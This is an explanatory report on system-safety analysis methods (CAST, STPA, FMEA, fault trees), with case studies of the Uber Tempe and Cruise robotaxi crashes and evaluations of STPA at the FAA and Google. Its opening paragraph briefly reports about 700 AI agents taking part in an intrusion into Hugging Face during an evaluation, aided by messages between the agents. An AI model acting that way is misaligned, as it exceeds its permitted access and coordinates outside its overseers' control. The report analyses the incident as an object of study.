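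In the largest incident in the set, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI attributed the intrusion to impossible tasks in the evaluation, the agents' persistence over long tasks, and messages between them. These are good starting points for a CAST analysis, in which investigators would then ask who checked that the tasks were possible, who could see the messages, and why continuing the evaluation seemed reasonable to the staff in charge.

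People may be reluctant to answer such questions if the answers can be used against them. At a workshop held by the US standards agency NIST, Turri's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposed a mandatory national repository of first-hand reports, which authorities could validate and investigate, and an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records of what happened in systems with several agents, which could be used both in a blame-free CAST and to decide liability. Using one record for both avoids disputes about the facts, but it works better for recording the agents' actions than the staff's explanations, because an engineer who expects a lawsuit has good reason to say as little as possible about why a decision seemed right.

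*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* points out that a company with an existing STPA could begin a CAST quickly after an incident, because both use the same kind of control structure. The investigators would still have to check the control-structure diagram against what people actually did. In the care-management case, a diagram drawn from the hospital's rules would have shown doctors exercising independent judgement, but enrolment looked much like a random draw among patients with similar scores.

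## The fatal Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test vehicles hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which does not assign blame, investigated the crash for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the vehicle's logs, video of the operator, interviews and company records.

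### The last six seconds

The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The vehicle was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected Herzberg.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as staying in a lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. The "other" class had no goal, so the software treated objects in it as stationary.

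| Seconds before impact | Class | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary; not in the way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the way |
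| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the vehicle's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's path; recognised an emergency but held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors tracked Herzberg until the crash, but the software kept losing the record of her movement. It also had no built-in assumption that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her movement alone only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

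Uber had designed the final delay deliberately. It had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit, the software held back the brakes for one second to check that the danger was real and to let the operator take over. It did not warn the operator of this delay. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

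Removing the one-second wait alone would have achieved much less than also letting the braking build up faster. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any delay in the brakes, suggests that immediate braking within Uber's limits would still have left an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph, because the braking had to build up so slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

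### The other controllers

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for which system's commands took priority. In STAMP's terms, the brakes had two uncoordinated controllers, and Uber solved the problem by removing one. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed on priority rules with Volvo so that both systems could run together.

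The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors.

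Her inattention was also predictable. People are poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and she had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each vehicle from two people to one. The remaining operator also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, and although supervisors rarely watched the recordings, in the year before the crash they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine of them.

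Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in doing so. The division trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, whom they met regularly, but its software made no allowance for them. Some people in the company therefore knew about a danger that the designers had left out, and nobody was responsible for bringing that knowledge into the design.

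State and federal regulators had little control over testing. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing vehicles with an operator inside. The federal government asked developers to submit safety reports voluntarily, but did not evaluate them. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and have experts assess the application before granting a permit.

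### The CAST analysis

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton (2019) applied eight methods to the Tempe crash to help the RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity, choose one for a trial of road crash investigation. One of the eight was CAST, which Stanton calls STAMP-CAST. The study was published eight months before the NTSB's final report, so Stanton had to work from the preliminary report and news coverage.

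The control structure runs from international bodies down to the vehicle and its surroundings. Stanton sorted the flaws at each level into three groups: inadequate enforcement of constraints, inadequate execution of commands, and inadequate feedback. Each group has subtypes, such as an unidentified hazard or a time lag.

| Level | Main parties | Flaws recorded |
|---|---|---|
| International context | International standards body ISO, Volvo | No standards for vehicle automation; Volvo let Uber disable its safety system |
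| Government | Federal and state governments | No regulations or risk assessment for testing automated vehicles |
| Agencies and associations | Regulators, engineering society SAE, local council | No standards for road tests; a paved strip between the carriageways looked like a crossing |
| Company | Uber | Training did not prevent phone use; engineers disabled Volvo's system |
| Local supervision | Police, Uber supervisors | Police did not stop a pedestrian who had taken drugs |
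| Operation | Operator, driving software | No braking; no warning to the operator |
| Surroundings | Pedestrian, road, signs | The pedestrian did not obey the sign |

The levels show that much more went wrong than one person looking at a phone. But the hierarchy doesn't always show who controls whom. Volvo appears above the federal government, which regulates the cars Volvo sells in America. Stanton acknowledges that the method assumes a hierarchy, while real relationships may not form one. The entry about the police also seems to lead to no practical requirement, since it would be impractical for officers to check everyone on foot.

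Other problems come from relying on early evidence. Stanton writes that Uber's software called for emergency braking, but engineers had disabled it. The final report describes two separate controllers. Volvo's system was off, and Uber's software held back its own braking for one second. An engineer who relied on the earlier account might restore Volvo's system and leave the one-second wait in place.

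Stanton also concluded that the failures were mainly of control, not feedback. This is hard to accept because the final report describes clear gaps in feedback. Supervisors seldom looked at the video that showed what operators were doing, and the software did not tell the operator when it suppressed braking.

CAST should also explain why each person's actions made sense at the time, but Stanton's analysis ends with the list of flaws. It attributes the operator's phone use to poor training and procedures. Stanton's fault tree, a much older kind of analysis, adds that the operator may have watched the show because of repetitive eight-hour shifts, being alone in the vehicle, and complacency about reliable automation. The NTSB later made complacency one of its central findings. CAST has a place for such reasons, so they are missing because Stanton applied it briefly, not because of a limit in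 the method.

The study's recommendations come from a different method, AcciMap, which uses a diagram to link decisions and events at levels from government to equipment. They include permits for road tests, two people in each vehicle, working factory safety systems, and keeping phones in the glovebox. Events after the crash support several of these. The NTSB recommended an approval process, and Uber went back to two operators and kept Volvo's factory braking system on. The recommendations also include better street lighting, but the NTSB found the existing lights bright enough for the operator to have seen Herzberg. None of the recommendations deals specifically with how the software recognises or tracks people.

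### Beyond "misclassified"

The perception system appears in Stanton's CAST analysis only as an "early misclassification of pedestrian", under unidentified hazards. This placement is odd because an unidentified hazard is a danger the designers overlooked, whereas software that takes a pedestrian for a vehicle has a wrong process model. Stanton's table of control flaws has no entry for wrong process models, although the accompanying description of the method mentions flaws in mental models.

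Uber's system recorded the class and predicted path of each object, so NTSB investigators could read much of its process model from the log. Nobody can read a process model from the weights of a network like the one in the emergency braking example. The log shows two successive causes. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software did not brake because its process model was wrong. After that, the process model correctly placed a bicycle in the vehicle's path, which was accurate enough, but the control algorithm suppressed braking. A better classifier might have prevented this crash, but the control algorithm would still have suppressed braking the next time the software recognised someone late.

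An analyst can also write constraints that make the vehicle less dependent on the classifier. For example:

- The software must keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes.
- The software must allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere on the road.

Uber made both changes after the crash. When it simulated the crash with the new software, the vehicle recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation doesn't show which change mattered most, because Uber tested them together and the new software also classified her correctly.

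It remains unclear why the original classifier never recognised a person pushing a bicycle. The NTSB gives two reasons: she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. The lack of a crosswalk better explains why the system predicted her path incorrectly than why it misclassified her, and the general difficulty of identifying objects could explain almost any error.

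To go further, investigators would have to treat the developers as controllers. They could ask how many people pushing bicycles were in the training data, how annotators had labelled them, whether anyone had tested the classifier on them at night, and who decided that the results were good enough. Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, so the company had many chances to record unusual pedestrians. In the patient-selection case, similar questions pointed to the choice of label.

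### How CAST scored

Human factors researchers Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker rated the eight methods. Only CAST and AcciMap covered all six levels of the system, from equipment to government policy. The researchers also checked the methods against seven principles of how accidents happen, such as multiple causes, poor feedback, and gradual drift from safe to unsafe practice. AcciMap covered the most principles, with six.

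The table gives the remaining ratings for CAST and three of the other methods. Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to study gradual drift at an AI developer.

| Criterion | CAST | AcciMap | Fault tree | FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reliability | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Evidence of validity | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Complexity | High | Low | Medium | High |
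| Reliance on subject experts | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Ease of tracing influences | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Suitability for road accidents | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Built-in classification of causes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ease of use | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Time needed | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Training needed | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Ease of interpretation | Medium | High | High | Low |
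| Tools needed | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Evidence of practical impact | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |

Stanton recommended AcciMap, which was a sensible choice for the RAC Foundation because police forces would be collecting the data and AcciMap takes little time or training. CAST has a built-in classification that is useful for comparing many crashes, and Stanton proposed developing one for AcciMap.

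The scores are less useful for judging which method explains an accident best, because they are expert judgements about what each method typically covers and how hard it is to use, not counts of the causes each one found in Tempe. The study doesn't give separate scores for the three raters, so readers can't tell how closely they agreed. It also doesn't explain "not applicable", which for reliability and validity probably means a lack of evidence, not a bad result.

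The criteria also favoured AcciMap, because the seven principles come from the work of Jens Rasmussen, who devised the method. Stanton accepts that AcciMap's good result on them is unsurprising. Stanton had also helped to develop one of the other methods, a network analysis called EAST-BL, but the raters gave it low or middling ratings on most criteria, so there is no sign that they favoured it.

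The same study produced all eight analyses from the same sources, and the diagrams mostly show the same facts in different arrangements. A fairer test of the methods would give the same evidence to separate teams, each trained in one method, and compare their findings with a later, fuller investigation. The Tempe crash would have suited this well, because the final report came out after the eight analyses.

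### Later analyses of responsibility and risk

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) coded 48 official, corporate and news reports on the crash and grouped the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. Macrae built these categories from the evidence instead of starting with a control structure.

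Macrae's summary contains several facts that a CAST analysis would need. Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests. Staff who noticed a danger could not halt testing, which in a control structure is a missing control action. Some operators reportedly felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible, which helps to explain why people kept testing. Macrae's domains are useful for comparing this crash with failures elsewhere, but a label such as "cultural" doesn't identify who should change what.

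*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) maps who was responsible for what. It distinguishes four kinds of responsibility: having a task, causing an outcome, being legally liable, and deserving moral blame or praise. Its diagrams link people, organisations and software to tasks and mark how each task fell short, for example because it was late or insufficient.

Ryan and colleagues marked seven of the NTSB's findings as causal, including the disabled braking, the weak risk analysis and the lack of government oversight. Only the operator's inattention led to a criminal conviction, after she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had said that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. Ryan and colleagues argue that failures elsewhere increased the burden on the operator, since an earlier warning would have given her more time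 to act. CAST deliberately sets blame aside, so it would not show that only some of those who contributed to the crash were held legally responsible.

Their map and Stanton's control structure both represent Uber mostly as a single party, because public documents do not identify who made each decision. This level of detail is enough to recommend better risk assessment, but not to establish what the person who approved the one-second wait knew about the operators' phone use.

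### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Nobody appears to have published a CAST of the crash on 2 October 2023 in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, but Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) gives enough detail to show what one would have to include. A human-driven car knocked the pedestrian into the path of the robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi's software wrongly identified a side impact, and a twentieth of a second later the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). The central UCA is "the software moves the vehicle when a person is underneath it". The control structure would need to include the remote assistants in Arizona, who connected within five seconds but too late to forbid a movement that had already begun. It would also need to include Cruise's crisis team, which did not clearly establish that the dragging had happened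 until 3:45 the next morning, and the federal regulator, because Cruise's first report to it left the dragging out. Investigators would have to ask why pulling over immediately had seemed safe. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. Stranded robotaxis are a real danger too, and Omnex's *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of AV Fleets* (2026) starts from a blackout in San Francisco during which Waymo's robotaxis stood still and blocked traffic. A rule that the vehicle must stay where it is after a collision would therefore need a second rule specifying who checks underneath it and how soon they must decide whether it can move.

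## How STPA compares with other methods and what practitioners report

Most of the evidence so far comes from analysts who applied STPA or CAST to one system and judged the result themselves. Better evidence would come from people who compared several methods on the same system, or who tried STPA without having a stake in it. Some such evidence exists, but hardly any of it concerns learned components.

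### An experiment with students

The usual alternatives to STPA are fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In fault tree analysis, the engineer starts with an unwanted event, such as a train's doors opening in a tunnel, and works backwards to the combinations of failures and conditions that could cause it. If the engineer knows how likely each of these is, they can also use the tree to calculate the probability of the event. In FMEA, the engineer starts instead with a single component or step and lists how it could fail and what would follow. The engineer then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

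Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared the three methods using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. Three groups of seven students each used every method once, each time on a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. For each method, they had two hours of training and then two hours to write a list of safety requirements for the software.

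| Average result | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all types of requirement found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

The first row, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", shows how long each method's list of requirements was compared with the other two. Recall normally means the share of all real requirements that a method finds. But the three averages add up to exactly 100%, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner seem to have added the lists together without removing duplicates. Three perfect methods would then each score 33%. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe no check on whether the requirements were correct.

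The second row is a better measure because a group can't improve its score by repeating the same kind of requirement. STPA was only slightly ahead of FMEA on this measure. Some of the types came from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA.

The STPA groups wrote about 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups but took 23% longer, so they wrote roughly 10% more per minute. They used almost the full two hours, so they might have found more without the limit. Each group handed in one joint list, so the experiment compares only three lists per method.

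None of the three systems contained a learned component. The result may still apply to writing safety requirements for systems that do, because such requirements seldom depend on the type of controller. It provides little evidence about explaining why a neural network would violate them.

### Why a longer list can be worse

Suppose, hypothetically, that one method produces 100 hazards and another produces 60, and an expert checks both lists. The first list has 60 entries that are duplicates or impossible, and 4 of the remaining 40 could kill someone. The second has 10 such entries, and 12 of the remaining 50 could kill someone. The first method has the higher raw count, but the second found more real hazards and three times as many deadly ones.

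An analyst can lengthen a list of hazards without learning anything, for instance by splitting "the doors close on a person" into separate entries for adults, children and wheelchair users. The split is sometimes useful, because a sensor may miss a small child, but often it only gives reviewers more to read. The people who built the system may already know about a hazard that is real and serious.

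For a fair comparison, someone who doesn't know which method produced which entry should merge the duplicates, remove the impossible entries and rate the rest. The comparison is better still if the system has flaws that the organisers know about and the analysts don't.

### Aviation authorities try the method

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a study that came close to this, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, July 2024; reissued by the FAA with a minor correction in May 2025). About 20 experts learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that other teams had already analysed by the standard methods. The experts came from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the UN's aviation agency and NASA. They learned which problems had occurred in operation only after they had finished.

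The experts found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked. In the final survey, all of them said STPA was better at identifying assumptions about automation and its users. They recommended making STPA part of safety assessment.

Their verdict matters because more than 80% of them had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, so they knew the existing methods well. But the report presents their opinions and doesn't count the flaws that each method found and missed. Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. Most of the experts also believed that STPA would catch the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents more reliably than current practice, but they gave this answer after long discussions of those accidents, when the flaws were easy to see.

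Two cases in the report's appendix are more persuasive, although Thomas is a source for both. In one, separate teams of professionals analysed a cooling system using STPA, fault trees and FMEA, without knowing about the incidents in the real system. Only the analysts using STPA identified the design flaws that had led to those incidents.

The other case concerns a Rolls-Royce aircraft engine controller that had passed its reviews and flown for two years. STPA revealed a catastrophic flaw and 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour, and the company had to make several late design changes. Similar controllers on other aircraft, which regulators had approved without an STPA, later shut down both engines unexpectedly, and this happened twice. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the shutdowns happened exactly as the analysts had predicted, and the changes made after the second one matched those the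 analysts had proposed years before.

A prediction that comes true is much better evidence than a long list of predictions. But an analysis with dozens of predictions has dozens of chances to match a later event, so a few matches don't show how accurate the whole list was. Predictions that never come true aren't necessarily wrong, since a hazard can be real and never cause an accident.

The appendix summarises 60 published uses of STPA in aviation, and every comparison favours STPA. That may be because the method is better, or because companies seldom publish disappointing trials. One entry mentions artificial intelligence in flight testing but gives no result. Thomas and Van Houdt don't describe a learned component in any of the systems the experts analysed. The finding about assumptions should still apply to learned components, because a designer who assumes that a physician will notice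 a false sepsis alarm can be wrong whether a formula or a neural network raised the alarm.

### Google's experience

Google has used STPA to prevent failures in its own software. In its pilot, two engineers worked part-time for five months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports, from Google's account, that finding the same defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is a judgement made in hindsight.

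Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, give an example of what such an analysis looks for. One Google program reduces the computing resources reserved for a service that doesn't use them all. In 2021 it received a figure for a critical service's usage that was far too low, so it scheduled a large cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but the program sent no warning, and the cut caused a major outage. Engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated its cuts and much less to the information it received. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that this imbalance is common, and that analyses that took only weeks have found hundreds of scenarios in Google's systems.

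In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineer Theo Klein describes the design of a program that would add road closures to Google Maps. It would compare each new file of closures with the previous file and add whatever was new. When Klein and the developers asked how a closure could be missing from the map, they realised that if the program failed to add a closure once, the next comparison would show no difference. The closure would then never appear, and Google Maps might send drivers into a parade.

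The team found three gaps in the first 90 minutes. Five engineers spent a total of 27 hours finding and fixing seven design flaws, and the fixes fit within that time because nobody had written the code yet. Seven flaws that the developers accepted and fixed are better evidence than hundreds of scenarios of unknown importance. But everyone had approved the design before Klein's analysis, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from STPA and how much from 27 more hours of attention. To find out, Google would have to give another team the same design and time without STPA.

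Neither program has a learned component in these descriptions, though Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that AI is now central to almost every Google product. The lesson about feedback applies to learned components too, since a neural network deciding on the cuts would also have needed the correct usage figure. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, says that STPA narrows a search from millions of lines of code to the few hundred where the unsafe decision occurs. That advantage doesn't carry over to a neural network, because its decisions depend on weights and an engineer can't correct them by rewriting a line.

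### What machine learning practitioners thought

Rismani and colleagues' 2022 interviews concern machine learning directly, but they record first impressions rather than results. The 30 participants worked at six companies and dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. None had expertise in safety engineering.

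Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked about current practice, then explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using that of a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes, followed by ten minutes of discussion about how participants would apply the method to a system they had assessed before. The interviewer alternated the order of the two methods.

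Participants wanted more structure. Their companies had no agreed definition of social and ethical risk, and several described assessments that began with free-form brainstorming. They liked FMEA's ordered steps, which some found similar to exercises they already did. They also liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose, and that it covers relations between a model and the people and systems around it. One manager thought a control structure would help limit the search for problems, which otherwise kept expanding.

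They also saw technical difficulties. Some couldn't see how to divide a large model into functions for FMEA or draw its control structure for STPA. Others wondered how either method could help with a language model that has no defined use. An ethicist warned that feedback loops are a crude substitute for social relations. Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can be used to decide whether a system should exist at all. For example, an analyst could make gender-guessing software slightly safer without addressing the objection to automating that guess.

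The most serious obstacles came mainly from how companies operate, rather than from either method. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a risk assessment can delay a launch. The people who assess a risk often can't order anyone to reduce it. Some companies let teams choose whether to have an ethical review. One product manager said that the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Participants expected STPA to need more training than FMEA and wanted concrete evidence that it worked before they tried it.

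The interviews left too little time for useful comments on loss scenarios, the part of STPA that matters most for learned components. Only two participants were engineers, although engineers would have to supply much of the information for writing these scenarios. Rismani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine learning.

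### Interest without much use

In February 2025, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* still described STPA and FMEA as rarely adopted for products with machine learning. Even at Google, which has taught STPA since 2021, interest has spread faster than use. Holthaus reports that a three-day workshop filled within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most attendees never tried STPA on their own system. An earlier two-day course taught only how to draw control structures, but that was too little time to learn to draw them at a useful level of detail.

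Google has nevertheless continued to promote the method. In March 2026, Klein and Barroso offered in *STPA for Software Workshop* to teach it to engineers from other companies. Training matters because an untrained team can use STPA for years and still leave out most of the required work, as happened in the project Thomas and Young audited.

Regulation could encourage adoption of STPA, but at present it can also discourage it. The experts in the FAA's evaluation pointed out that a manufacturer who uses a more powerful method may find new problems, and then has to explain them to a regulator who would not otherwise have asked about them. The manufacturer may face a longer approval process than a competitor who did not look for such problems. The FAA also lacks guidance for judging an STPA, and its staff have too little experience with the method. AI developers could face the same disincentive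 if a regulator required them to disclose the hazards they find but did not require a particular method of searching for them.

### Is it worth the cost?

STPA takes time from people who know the system, and it was the slowest method in the student experiment. Its supporters reply that a team can stop early and still benefit. Klein says that Google's engineers usually complete only about 20% of an analysis, because by then they have found so much to fix. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes another small analysis of a programme that selects training material on generative AI for a company's staff. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 hours of work in total. They called the result accurate but "not exhaustive".

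This is a good reply for a team that would otherwise do no analysis, but a partial analysis lacks the completeness that is one of the main reasons for choosing STPA. Slides from a Google conference talk (USENIX, 2025) describe the output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". A team that has examined a fifth of its control structure has no such list. Supporters can claim that STPA is quick or that it is thorough, but the 27 hours spent on road closures don't show that it is both.

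The hours also don't include the years it takes to become an expert. Thomas and Van Houdt say that an STPA team should have a facilitator who has led large, successful projects, and that success is limited without one. This may be true, but it makes the method harder to test, because its supporters can blame any poor result on the facilitator. The Stuttgart students had two hours of training and still wrote their longest lists with STPA.

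### Would another analyst find the same hazards?

Carlucci and colleagues accepted that other analysts would probably have found different hazards, but said that readers can inspect each judgement. This is an advantage over brainstorming, because a reviewer can trace each requirement back to a hazard and a loss and dispute any link.

Thomas and Van Houdt report that several groups with standard training later analysed the Rolls-Royce engine controller and consistently found its flaws. They don't report how closely the groups' full lists of findings agreed. An engine controller also has a fixed purpose, a written specification and a small number of commands, so it leaves analysts much less freedom than a text-to-image model or a company full of coding agents. No second team independently repeated the analysis in any of the cases described so far.

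STPA, fault trees and FMEA all depend on judgement. An engineer decides which failures to put in a fault tree, and two engineers may score the same failure differently in an FMEA. STPA's reliance on judgement is therefore a reason to have two people do the analysis rather than to prefer another method.

### How to rank hazards without probabilities

STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so a team has no obvious way to decide what to fix first. STPA's supporters reply that for new software, nobody has the data for a meaningful estimate. The practitioners in the 2022 interviews also had trouble estimating likelihood. One said they couldn't tell whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely, and FMEA requires that kind of score.

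A made-up score can do more harm than no score. Suppose an FMEA team gives a fatal failure 10 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 5 for difficulty of detection, and gives a minor inconvenience 2, 8 and 5. The products are 50 and 80, so the company deals with the inconvenience first. If the team had guessed 2 instead of 1 for the likelihood of the fatal failure, that failure would have scored 100 and come first.

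Google ranks its scenarios mainly by how much a loss would cost to prevent, and also by how many ways it could occur. This is practical for cheap fixes, which hardly need a probability to justify them. It works less well for expensive fixes, because one common route to a loss can be far more dangerous than ten rare ones.

The supporters' reply is weaker for learned components than for ordinary software, because developers routinely measure how often a model is wrong, as with the missed cases and false alarms of the sepsis model. An analyst who ignores these error rates loses useful information. The rates hold only for inputs that resemble the test data, so the analyst can use STPA to look for situations where they don't hold, such as a camera in fog, and ask the developers to measure the error rate there too.

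### Nobody can prove that the list is complete

Boeing used STPA on a system that makes an aircraft roll and yaw from side to side for flight tests. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, one purpose was to answer the chief pilot, who had asked how the engineers could prove that they had thought of everything that could go wrong. The engineers found many scenarios that nobody had considered, although the company had already used the system in similar tests. The safety board accepted the results. However, finding scenarios that were missed before doesn't prove that the new list is complete.

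The usual reply is that no method can prove this, and that a systematic search is still better than an unsystematic one. That is reasonable, since an analyst who works through every command and all four types of unsafe control action will probably overlook less than one who writes down whatever comes to mind. But a full table can be mistaken for proof, when the analyst may have left out a whole controller.

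A company could estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams work separately. Suppose the first team finds 40 real hazards and the second finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 30 are probably about half of all the hazards, which suggests a total of about 60. Together the teams found 50, so about 10 remain. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same hazards, as two teams with the same training easily could. The company would learn more if one team used STPA and the other used a different method.
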